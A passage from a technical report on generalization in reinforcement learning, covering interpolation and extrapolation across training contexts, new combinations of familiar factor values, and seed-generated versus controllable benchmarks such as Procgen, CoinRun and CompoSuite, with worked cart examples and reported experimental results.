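and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. An older intuition behind the result, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also relies on, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. A new point therefore tends to fall outside the others even when it comes from the same distribution.

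Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took the internal features that a trained image-recognition network computes for a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet. When they kept 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such networks recognize new images well, they concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

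New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when the images depend on only a few underlying quantities. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data that varied along a single curve, and new points still fell outside the hull because the curve bent through many dimensions. For example, suppose the cart's camera image is one row of 20 pixels, one for each meter of track, and the cart lights up the pixel at its position. In training, the cart starts at every meter except the twelfth, and in the test it starts at the twelfth. The test is interpolation in position, because the twelfth meter lies between the eleventh and the thirteenth, but extrapolation in pixels, because pixel 12 is dark in every training image and therefore in any average of them.

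A test context can also be outside the training hull in factors while its first image is inside the hull in pixels. For example, if friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training and the test changes only the friction, to 0.1, the first image of the episode looks exactly like the training images.

The label "interpolation" therefore means little until the experimenter names the space. Procgen's observations are 64 by 64 color images, so their space has 12,288 dimensions. If Balestriero and colleagues' finding carries over to game screens, which they did not test, almost every new frame would be extrapolation, and the word would no longer separate one benchmark from another. Measuring in factors keeps the distinction and shows which setting to change, but the network may treat the factors quite differently from the experimenter.

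Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, responded by training a second network to compress the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers. After this compression, most test samples were inside the hull of the training samples, and better models needed fewer dimensions. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the two papers measured different spaces, and Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression methods can make points outside the hull appear to be inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion, so both he and Balestriero's group doubt that it explains performance.

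In reinforcement learning, interpolation and extrapolation can also be defined over the states an agent can visit. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likens interpolation to testing in states that the agent could reach but does not visit under its own policy, and extrapolation to testing in states that it could not reach at all. Starting the cart at 18 meters is extrapolation in terms of factors, but it resembles interpolation in terms of reachable states, because the agent could have driven there during training.

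### One training context and smooth dynamics

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) gives a concrete example of the built-in assumptions that Kirk and colleagues suggest extrapolation needs. The agent gathers data in a single context, so every other context requires extrapolation. The method assumes that the dynamics and rewards change smoothly with the context, that the agent can observe the context, and that the experimenter can supply the derivatives, which measure how fast the next state and the reward change with the context.

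The method, called context sample enhancement, uses these derivatives to invent experience from nearby contexts. If an action in training context $c_0$ led to next state $s'$, the method estimates the next state in context $c$ as

$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

where $T$ gives the next state as a function of the context. It corrects the reward in the same way and trains the agent on the altered data.

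Let the context be the cart's mass $m$, with $m = 1$ in training. Pushing the cart from rest for a tenth of a second gives it a speed of $0.1/m$, whose derivative at $m = 1$ is $-0.1$. For a mass of 1.1, the method predicts a speed of 0.09, while the true value is about 0.0909. For a mass of 1.2, it predicts 0.08, while the true value is about 0.0833. Doubling the distance from the training mass makes the error almost four times as large. With the heavy load, which corresponds to a mass of 2.5, the method predicts a speed of −0.05, meaning that the cart would move backward when the agent pushes it forward.

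Chapman and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. For a fixed policy and a small enough discount factor, the error in the predicted return grows no faster than the square of the distance between the contexts. They checked this on a grid where an agent must reach a goal without slipping off a cliff. They used a slip probability of 0.1 as the training context and calculated the error exactly for 100 other values. Close to the training context, the error grew with the square of the distance.

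They then trained agents on simulated control tasks and compared their method with a baseline that used only the training context and with local domain randomization, an idealized competitor that had access to the true dynamics of nearby contexts. They trained 10 policies per method and averaged the return over 64 runs per policy. In a task where a simulated cheetah must run at a given speed, their method and domain randomization did nearly as well at target speeds between 0 and 2 as in the training context, while the baseline got worse. Above 2.6, the baseline was best. In a pendulum task with a variable goal, their method consistently beat the baseline and did much better than domain randomization in some contexts. In a task where a four-legged robot must run in a given direction, their method mostly matched domain randomization but did worse for some directions.

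Agents trained in a single context can therefore do well outside it, but much of this success depends on the equations. The derivatives provide information about contexts in which the agent has never acted, and the synthetic data cover a region around the training context, so a nearby test is closer to interpolation within that region. The method also requires deterministic transitions and a context that the agent can observe, so it would not help with a load that the agent has to infer.

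### Larger problems and smaller memories

Another way to extrapolate is to choose a description in which the test is no longer far from training. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyzes this approach with a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid and must find a goal. It never sees its position, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). In training it starts within three steps of the goal, which allows 24 starting positions. In the test it starts exactly $n$ steps away, and $n$ can be much larger than three. The rules, observations and rewards stay the same, so this is state variation with extrapolation in distance.

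An agent can follow a rule such as "keep going while it gets warmer, and turn when it gets colder", which works at 3 steps and at 300. An agent that memorized the best move for each position would fail at any new distance. Mustakim and Lehnert show that the agent only needs to sort its past moves and observations into eight groups, one for each movement direction, which they call abstract states. These states don't depend on distance, so a test at 300 steps involves only abstract states that the agent already met in training.

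They prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose in the test, and they trace the loss to four sources:

- The abstract states may merge situations that call for different actions.
- Training may be too short for the agent to learn about every abstract state.
- The test may lead to abstract states that were rare or absent in training.
- The same abstract states may behave differently in the test.

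Adding abstract states reduces the first problem but worsens the second and third, so the predicted loss is U-shaped in the number of abstract states. One term of the bound grows as $(n_a - 1)/(T + n_a - 1)$, where $n_a$ is the number of abstract states and $T$ the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, this term is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 80% for 4,096. The bound leaves out constant factors, so these figures are meaningful only relative to each other.

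The length of the agent's memory controls the number of abstract states in the experiment. Each step consists of one of four moves and one of two signals, so a memory of one step has 8 possible contents and a memory of four steps has 4,096. Suppose an agent starts three steps from the goal in training and always heads straight for it, so it never gets more than three warm signals in a row. If it remembers four steps, a run of four warm signals in the test is new to it, even though the right response is the same as after three. If it remembers only two, its memory at the end of that run matches one it had in training.

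The analysis gives conditions under which this kind of extrapolation is possible, but it takes the grouping into abstract states as given. In the grid experiment, the researchers did not train an agent by trial and error. They computed the policy by listing the possible memories and, for each one, counting which action was best at the true positions consistent with it. They leave open how an agent could discover a suitable grouping from its own experience.

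## New combinations of familiar values

Suppose an agent learns to fetch red balls, red boxes and blue balls, and the test asks for a blue box. Blue objects and boxes both occurred in training, but never a blue box. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of test combinatorial interpolation. To define it exactly, let $F_i$ be the set of values that factor $i$ took in training. A test context $c = (c_1, \dots, c_d)$ is a new combination of familiar values if

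$$c_i \in F_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad c \notin C_{\text{train}}.$$

For a continuous factor such as friction, $F_i$ is the interval or intervals that training covered, because an exact value like 0.7312 would almost never occur twice.

### The triangle and the box

Kirk and colleagues give two conflicting rules for this category. Their main text requires a new combination to lie in the convex hull of the training contexts, while a figure caption requires only that the values all occurred in training, but not together. In their friction and gravity example, the hull is a triangle, but combinations of familiar values fill the whole square from 0.5 to 1 on both axes. The new combinations they list satisfy only the caption's rule.

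Kirk and colleagues do not mention this conflict, and the calculation that follows is not theirs. Suppose training varies $d$ factors one at a time, starting from a shared corner. Rescale each factor so that the corner is 0 and the far end of the range is 1. The familiar values now fill a box of volume 1. Every training context has at most one value above 0, so a weighted average of training contexts can be any list of non-negative numbers with a sum of at most 1. Let $V_d$ be the volume of this region. If the last factor has the value $t$, the other factors must add up to at most $1-t$, which shrinks their region by a factor of $1-t$ in each direction. Therefore

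$$V_d = \int_0^1 (1-t)^{d-1}\, V_{d-1}\, dt = \frac{V_{d-1}}{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_d = \frac{1}{d!}.$$

| Number of factors | Share of the box inside the hull | How far all factors can move together and stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% of their ranges |
| 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 10% |

The share is the same if the shared point lies in the middle of the ranges instead of at a corner. With ten factors, the hull rule therefore excludes almost every context that combines familiar values in a new way.

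The hull rule can also allow unfamiliar values. If the only training contexts are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), the hull contains (0.75, 0.75), although neither factor had the value 0.75 in training.

The value-by-value rule fits the idea of familiar values in new combinations better than the hull does. Unlike the hull, it does not depend on the scale of measurement, and it works for factors without an order, such as color and shape. The hull is still useful because it identifies the milder cases. In the friction and gravity example, a context in the triangle is at most 0.25 from the nearest training context, while (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 away. A researcher who reports a score on "combinatorial interpolation" should say which rule defined the test contexts.

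The word "interpolation" has a third use in this area. Benjamins and colleagues use it when at least part of the test context lies within the training distribution, and use "extrapolation" only when the whole context lies outside. By that wording, a friction of 0.2 with a gravity of 0.5 would be interpolation, but Kirk and colleagues list this context as extrapolation because the friction is outside its training range.

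### Training on one factor at a time

Kirk and colleagues expect tests to become much harder when training never varies two factors together, because the agent cannot learn that they vary independently. The cart on the track shows what is missing. Let its motor strength $k$ range from 0.5 to 1 and its mass $m$ from 1 to 2, so that a push accelerates it at $k/m$. Training varies $k$ with $m=1$, and $m$ with $k=1$. Two rules for the acceleration fit every training context perfectly:

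$$a = \frac{k}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a = k + \frac{1}{m} - 1.$$

The two rules disagree when both factors change. With $k=0.5$ and $m=2$, the true acceleration is 0.25, but the additive rule predicts 0, which would mean that the cart does not respond to a push. A single episode with a weak motor and a heavy cart would show which rule is right, while any number of additional training episodes with one factor at its default would not.

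This test takes the agent outside its experience in another way. In training, the acceleration was never below 0.5, so a cart moving at 2 meters per second could always stop within 4 meters. The weak, heavy cart needs 8 meters because its acceleration, which determines when to brake, is lower than any in training, even though both factors have familiar values.

The gap between the two rules is $(1-k)(1-1/m)$, which is small when the factors are near their defaults. If the experimenter records $k$ and $1/m$ as the factors, the gap is at most 0.0625 inside the hull but reaches 0.25 at the far corner of the box. Contexts inside the hull are therefore the ones where an agent can ignore how the factors interact.

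Benjamins and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, by varying the pole's length and the time between control updates. In one training set both factors varied freely, and in two others they varied together only slightly or not at all. The researchers trained agents with and without context values as extra inputs, each for 100,000 steps with 10 random seeds. Neither version handled new combinations reliably. The extra inputs helped most with long update intervals after the narrowest training, which the researchers found counterintuitive because they expected wider training to generalize further. When they varied pole length and gravity instead, the agent without the inputs did much better. They suspect that the effects of these two factors cancel out, in which case a new pair of values need not produce new behavior.

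Whether two factors interact can depend on how the experimenter defines them. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) describes tests of a robot under different lighting. Training data with right–bottom and left–middle shadows was enough for the unseen pairs right–middle and left–bottom. The same approach failed when the two factors were the lamp's position and direction. A plausible reason is that neither factor alone determines where the light falls, much as neither motor strength nor mass alone determines the cart's acceleration.

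### Five forms of compositional generalization

Linguists have a related idea called compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts and how they are combined. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers disagreed about whether neural networks generalize compositionally partly because they disagreed about what the term means. They proposed five separate tests for language models. Kirk and colleagues adapt three of these to an agent that stacks blocks. This report adds the block examples in the table for the other two, localism and overgeneralization.

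| Form | What it concerns | With blocks | Relation to the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombining known parts and rules | A new arrangement of familiar blocks | New combination |
| Productivity | Going beyond the lengths in training | A tower with more blocks than any in training | Extrapolation |
| Substitutivity | Replacing a part with an equivalent one | Blocks in a new color | Extrapolation along a cardinal factor |
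| Localism | Whether a part keeps its meaning inside a larger whole | Building the red tower in the same way when the instruction also asks for a blue one | Not determined by the range |
| Overgeneralization | How a model treats exceptions to a rule | A slippery block that does not support others | Not determined by the range |

Only systematicity and productivity correspond directly to a choice of training and test contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that the other three require additional structure in the environment, such as synonyms, tools that do the same job, or rules with exceptions. For example, a new block color tests substitutivity only if color doesn't affect how the blocks behave. The agent can then succeed by ignoring the color, even though it lies outside the training set.

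A test can combine several forms. *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) trained agents first on single colors or shapes, then on pairs of a color and a shape, and tested them on instructions with three such words. This tests productivity, because the instructions are longer than those in training, and systematicity, because some contain no pair from training. Agents trained in both stages earned a reward of 5.5 on both familiar and unseen combinations. Agents trained only on pairs did not match them, even with the same number of episodes on pairs.

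### Colors, shapes and verbs

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested agents in simulated rooms on combinations of words and objects held out of training in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. In one task, the agent had to find an object by color and shape. The researchers split the colors and the shapes into two groups each, trained the agent on three of the four pairings of groups, and tested it on the fourth. The agent always faced two objects, and the wrong one could share the color or the shape of the right one, so it had to use both words. On the held-out pairs, it chose correctly 97% of the time in a 3D room and 91% in a 2D grid. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only five agents in each condition.

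A harder task combined verbs with nouns. The agent learned to lift all ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. The researchers then asked it to put the other seven there. All agents did well in training.

| Environment | Success with the seven held-out objects |
|---|---|
| 2D grid, seen whole from above | 40% |
| 2D grid, view centered on the agent | 60% |
| 3D room, seen from the agent's position | 63% |

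Most of the difference came from the point of view. When the view moves with the agent, the agent always appears in the same place in its own image. Hill and colleagues think this makes reusable pieces of behavior easier to learn. In an earlier version of the 3D task with more objects, success on held-out objects exceeded 90%. The held-out combinations were equally new in each condition, so novelty alone does not predict the score.

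The variety of training objects mattered most for negation. The agent learned instructions such as "find a box" for every object, but instructions such as "find something that is not a box" for only some objects. It was then tested on negated instructions for the rest. When training included negated instructions for 6 objects, the agent was right 40% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. With 40 objects it was right 60% of the time, and with 100 objects 78%. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on 6 objects had learned that "not a box" meant "one of the other five", which doesn't help with a new object.

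The movements these verbs require depend very little on the object. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that lifting a pencil in the simulated room takes the same movements as lifting a toy helicopter. A new verb-object pair therefore requires the agent to apply a known skill to a new target. The same split would be harder for a robot that had to adjust its grip to each shape.

### How many combinations training needs

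Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, measured how many combinations a robot has to practice to succeed at the rest. Their simulated robot learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. In the main task, it picked up one of four objects, placed it in one of four containers and pressed one of four buttons, which made 64 possible combinations. Every object, container and button appeared in each training set, and the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. On the combinations left out of training, the robot succeeded 0.83% of the time after training on 4 combinations, 23.93% after 8 and 82.29% after 16.

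Wang and colleagues found that practice on pairs explains much of this. For a training set of a given size, the robot did better on combinations for which it had practiced more of the pairs: object with container, object with button, and container with button. Sixteen combinations are enough to cover all 48 pairs exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the options of each kind from 0 to 3, then, for each object and container, add their numbers, divide by 4, and pick the button whose number is the remainder. After training on 16 combinations that covered every pair, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of trials with the other 48, compared with 78.6% for a robot trained on all 64.

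If training starts from option 0 for each factor and changes one factor at a time, it uses 10 combinations, which cover only 21 of the 48 pairs. Of the 54 combinations left for testing, 27 contain two familiar pairs and 27 contain none. Training on 16 well-chosen combinations instead would cover all 48 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a policy's error can grow between training and test. One term compares how likely the other two options are, given the object, in training ($p$) and in the test ($q$):

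$$\sum_{c,b} \big|\,q(c,b \mid o) - p(c,b \mid o)\,\big|.$$

This term has a maximum of 2. If the test includes all 64 combinations equally often, the term is 1.875 for the 4-combination training set and 1.5 for the 16 combinations that cover every pair. This decrease is too small to explain a rise in success from under 1% to about 80%. If only the pairings of objects with containers are compared, the difference falls from 1.5 to 0. The robot's behavior seems to depend on pairs rather than on the full combination, and the general bound does not account for this.

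Covering every pair may not be necessary if some pairs are irrelevant, and it may not be sufficient if three factors interact. In a second task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but its instructions named only the second container, so it had to avoid that container when placing the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but had them cover fewer of the 12 pairs of first object and second container. With fewer pairs, the robot put both objects in the same container more often on unseen tasks.

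Another experiment tested whether the robot lacked skills or only failed to choose among them. A robot that had practiced only 4 combinations succeeded on 0.4% of the others. After one additional demonstration for each of the 64 combinations, it succeeded on 54.7%. So little practice could hardly have taught it to grasp and place objects, which suggests that it already had those skills. The 54.7% is not a zero-shot result, because the extra demonstrations included the test combinations.

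Robots can also learn shortcuts when two factors are linked in training. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input, on data in which each object appeared in only three regions of the workspace. The policy followed 44% of instructions when objects were in their training regions and 0% when they were in two other regions. In the other regions, it no longer reached reliably toward the object named in the instruction, because it had learned to associate objects with places. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) describes a similar bias in pretrained robot policies, which tend to follow visually prominent cues instead of the instruction. It recommends collecting more demonstrations for the factors that the policy neglects.

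### Splits of the same 256 tasks

*CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) shows how much tests with new combinations can vary. Each of the benchmark's 256 tasks combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or placing it on a shelf. All arms accept commands in the same 8-number format, so one policy can control any of them, and the tasks can be contexts of one contextual MDP.

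Researchers have split these tasks in several ways. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides a uniform split and a restricted split. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) holds out every task that combines the Panda arm with a wall blocking the object. The last column of the table is calculated from the design of each split.

| Split | Training tasks | Test tasks | Smallest group of values that never occurred together |
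|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 224 | 32 | Usually all four |
| One arm with one obstacle | 240 | 16 | Two |
| Restricted to one arm | 56 | 63 | Two |

In the uniform split, any three values occur together in four tasks. There is only about a 5% chance that 32 randomly drawn test tasks include all four tasks for some group of three values. The agent has therefore almost always practiced every combination of three values in a test task, and only the full combination of four is new.

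The restricted split is much harder. Training includes only one of the 64 tasks with the IIWA arm, and the other 63 are test tasks. Each test task therefore pairs the arm with at least one object, obstacle or objective that it never had in training, and in 27 of them all three are new to the arm. The split that holds out the combination of one arm and one obstacle is of intermediate difficulty, because the arm and the obstacle, a wall, each appear in many training tasks.

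Mendez and colleagues concluded that existing reinforcement-learning methods had shortcomings on this kind of composition. A score on CompoSuite is hard to interpret without knowing which split was used, because the percentage of tasks held out is a poor guide to how new they are. The uniform split holds out 12.5% of the tasks and the one-arm, one-obstacle split holds out 6.25%, but the second test set contains less familiar combinations.

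### Joining pieces of recorded runs

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, has a similar-sounding problem called trajectory stitching. Suppose one run takes the cart from rest at 2 meters to rest at 10 meters, and another takes it from rest at 10 meters to rest at 18. No run goes from 2 to 18, but an agent can make that trip by joining the two. OGBench, a benchmark for offline agents that must reach goals, also describes this as combinatorial.

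Many algorithms can do this by passing values backward through the data. If reaching 18 meters earns a reward, the second run gives the state at 10 meters a value $V(10)$. When the first run takes $n$ steps, the state at 2 meters then has the value

$$V(2) = \gamma^n\, V(10),$$

so the agent learns that driving to 10 meters is worthwhile. A table with one entry per state is enough for this calculation. Such a table would be useless for the blue box, because it has no entry for a state that never occurred.

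Stitching involves a new combination of familiar values only if the experimenter treats the start and the goal as factors. Starting at 2 meters and aiming for 18 meters is then such a combination. Stitching differs from other new combinations because every step of a successful path already appears in the data. An experimenter can check this by looking for a chain of recorded steps from the start to the goal.

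Passing values backward is not enough when the states themselves are new combinations. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar mix of familiar cars, pedestrians and trees. They found that value-based methods struggled in such states because their value predictions were unreliable, and they argue that more exploration alone cannot solve this. A policy that imitated successful runs generalized better. It used a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise.

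## Seed-generated and controllable environments

Kirk and colleagues call an environment controllable if the experimenter directly sets its factors of variation, such as friction, color and shape. An experimenter needs this control to test an agent on a new friction value or a new combination of color and shape. In Procgen and many similar benchmarks, the experimenter chooses only a random seed, from which a program builds each level. Kirk and colleagues call this black-box procedural content generation.

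### How a seed becomes a level

A seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed but random-looking sequence of numbers. The level-building program uses these numbers to make its choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. In CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues describe, the program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3. It then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles, all of which depend on the difficulty.

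Each of the other Procgen games generates levels in its own way. In Maze, the program picks a size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells and builds a random maze of that size. In Leaper, a game about crossing roads and rivers, it picks the number of lanes, and levels with many road lanes tend to have many water lanes. In BossFight, it also sets the enemy's health. Every game therefore has factors of variation, but the experimenter can't set them and needs extra work to find out their values.

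### Why seeds have no order or distance

The order of seed numbers is arbitrary because neighboring seeds start unrelated sequences of random numbers. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard Procgen split, with levels 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited stream from level 200 for testing. Renumbering the seeds at random would put test levels inside the training range without changing any level, so the test levels shouldn't count as extrapolation just because their seed numbers are higher, as they would if seeds were like friction values. Treating the seed as an unordered factor, like texture, doesn't help either, because every new seed would then count as extrapolation. A new seed also can't be a new combination of factor values, because that requires at least two factors and the seed is only one.

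Relations such as recombination and extrapolation exist only among the hidden factors, and a random set of seeds mixes them. Suppose a program makes ten independent choices with four equally likely options each, so there are about a million possible levels. A sample of 200 training levels almost certainly includes every option of every choice, but at most 0.02% of the possible levels. Nearly every test level is then a new combination of familiar values. If a rare obstacle also appears in one level in 1,000, the chance that no training level contains it is $0.999^{200} \approx 82\%$, and in that case a test level with the obstacle requires extrapolation. The test score averages over both kinds of level. Kirk and colleagues note that in Procgen it is difficult to verify that an agent faces truly new combinations.

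### One level, a few hundred levels or nearly all of them

With seeds alone, an experimenter can only decide how many levels to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols.

| Training levels | Test levels | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| One | All | None among purely seed-generated environments |
| A small random sample | All | Procgen, MarsExplorer |
| All except some held-out seeds | The held-out seeds | MiniGrid, the NetHack Learning Environment |

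Training on one level tests whether an agent's built-in assumptions are enough for it to generalize from that level to the whole game, because a single level gives no evidence of what it has in common with the others. Kirk and colleagues suspect that its difficulty is why nobody used this protocol. Cobbe and colleagues did train Procgen agents on single levels, but only to study exploration. They picked one difficult level in each of eight games, and PPO scored zero on all of them after 200 million steps.

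*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each MiniGrid agent on one level for 2 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 unseen levels. The aim was to use an agent's network weights to predict how well it generalizes. Each agent trained on only one level because the study needed agents with very different scores, including zero, and agents trained on many levels would have scored too similarly.

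A small random sample reveals memorization, but if the score drops, the experimenter can't tell which factor caused it.

Holding out a few seeds and training on all the others shows how well an algorithm learns a varied game, but it gives agents little opportunity to memorize levels. CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels saw about 2 million, and the better network solved 98.1% of training levels and 98.3% of test levels. Kirk and colleagues consider this protocol only a weak test of generalization, but they still recommend it as the standard for all of reinforcement learning, in place of testing agents in their training environment. Cobbe and colleagues caution that an algorithm that learns faster with unlimited levels won't always generalize better from a limited set.

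### A range for each factor

In a controllable environment, the experimenter sets each factor separately. Training can use one value, several values or the full range. The test can stay within the training values or, unless training covers the full range, go outside them. This gives five options per factor, so three factors give $5^3 = 125$ protocols, not counting those that link factors to each other. The experimenter can also test one factor at a time.

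Benchmarks of this kind use a single training context and many test contexts, but Kirk and colleagues found that these benchmarks focus on visual changes, which a policy can often ignore.

### How many levels an agent needs

For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They compared a network with three convolutional layers to a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

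| Training levels | Three layers, training | Three layers, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game as well as the network. In random mazes, agents with the deeper network and memory solved 68.1% of test mazes after training on 1,000, 87.5% after 16,000 and 99.1% after 128,000.

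Adding training levels can also raise the training score, whereas a larger training set usually lowers it in supervised learning. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with coins scattered over a larger level, the average training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The test return at the same three level counts rose from 2.2 to 8.9 and then 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels of a large training set help with the others. They later saw training scores rise with more levels in many Procgen games.

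*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) repeated the experiment with generated levels of Super Mario Bros. All the agents earned points for progress and winning. The "killer" also earned points for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 unseen levels that each agent won.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
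|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

These percentages are generous, because a level counted as won if the agent succeeded in any of ten attempts. An agent with a 7% chance per attempt would win such a level about half the time. The killer may have declined because training time was fixed. With 50,000 levels, each agent played each level less often, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies takes more practice to learn.

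The number of episodes also limits how many contexts an agent can experience. *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains an agent to plan deliveries in a simulated city, enlarged the pool of possible tasks from 200 to 144,000 but always trained on 2,400 episodes. The agent's income rose by 47%, and the last step, from 3,200 tasks to 144,000, contributed 11%. If episodes drew tasks uniformly, the agent met about 1,700 different tasks in the pool of 3,200 and 2,400 in the pool of 144,000, an increase of about 40% although the pool grew 45-fold. Increasing the number of training cities from one to eight raised income by 61%.

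Extra seeds add levels but no new rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) therefore separates three things that researchers have called "environment scaling": recording more runs, adding tasks under fixed rules, and adding new sets of rules. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that variety can matter even when the number of tasks stays the same. A language model trained on 20,000 programming problems of four types did better on mathematics problems, which were outside the training domain, than one trained on 20,000 programming problems of a single type.

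### Context efficiency

An agent is context-efficient if it needs few training contexts to reach a given test score, just as a sample-efficient agent needs few steps. In the CoinRun results, the deeper network solved 80% of test levels after training on 500 levels, while the three-layer network needed between 4,000 and 8,000 to reach the same score. With only 100 training levels, the two networks did equally well, so a benchmark with a single training set of that size would not have shown the difference.

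Kirk and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on training sets of several sizes. They expect new contexts to be expensive in real applications, where each one may be another patient or building. They also suggest studying the trade-off between more training steps and more contexts. Testing several sizes takes more computation, since each size requires new training runs. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that one Procgen run of 200 million steps takes about 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing five training-set sizes in all 16 games, with four runs each, would take about 7,680 GPU-hours. Cobbe and colleagues considered such experiments impractical to run regularly and chose 500 levels, close to where generalization begins to appear.

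An agent may also need fewer training contexts if they are well chosen. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) tests this by comparing agents trained on all 400 CoinRun levels in a set, on a selected half of them, and on a random half. The agents are tested on 600 other levels.

### The argument over seed-only benchmarks

Kirk and colleagues argue that purely seed-generated benchmarks hold back research on generalization. A higher Procgen score doesn't show whether a new method copes better with new layouts, new backgrounds or more enemies. To study one of these problems in isolation, a researcher has to label the generated levels or work through the generator's code, and even then setting a factor takes more work than reading its value.

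Researchers can partly get around this by filtering. Arimura and colleagues kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies. Filtering becomes inefficient for rare properties, since finding 500 levels with a property that occurs in one level in 1,000 requires generating about 500,000 levels. It also can't produce a value that the generator never draws.

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) instead varies the generator's difficulty setting, training agents on 500 CoinRun levels and testing them on more difficult ones. This is more specific than a random split, but difficulty affects the number of sections, their size and the obstacles together, so a drop in score doesn't identify which of these caused it.

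The argument for generating levels is that people can't design enough of them by hand. Cobbe and colleagues cite the Sonic Benchmark, where agents struggled to generalize from the few available levels and researchers found it hard to measure progress. Kirk and colleagues accept this argument and object only to environments that let the experimenter control nothing but the seed.

They therefore recommend combining generation with direct control, and give two examples. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, a program generates the layout of each floor, while the experimenter controls the visual features and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout. The experimenter can train an agent on one visual theme and test it on another, using many layouts for each. In MiniHack, which builds on the dungeon game NetHack, the experimenter can specify all or part of an environment in a description language and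 let the generator fill in the rest.

### Later suites

*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) applies this approach to Procgen by rewriting the source code of all 16 games. In the new version, researchers can set more than 200 parameters, change them between episodes and read the values the generator has drawn. Each step takes only about 10% longer. Apart from the seeds, the original lets them choose only between easy and hard mode, and some easy levels are harder than some hard ones.

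C-Procgen's parameters cover all four kinds of variation: map size (states), the size of the visible region (observations), the character's speed and jumping ability (dynamics), and the points for different events (rewards). An experimenter could train agents on levels of the platform game Ninja with one to three sections and test them on levels with four to six. The seed would still place the bombs, but it would be clear how the test levels differ from the training levels. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no evaluation protocols and that studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

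*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a game that combines survival and dungeon exploration over nine generated floors. Its program exposes the complete state of each generated world as a single object, which helps algorithms that design their own training levels. Some of these algorithms only need to replay old seeds, which a seed-only environment allows, but others need to edit levels directly. Matthews and colleagues define their two benchmarks by a budget of 1 million or 1 billion training steps, not by a split into training and test worlds. The effects of potions change at random between episodes, so the agent has to discover them each time.

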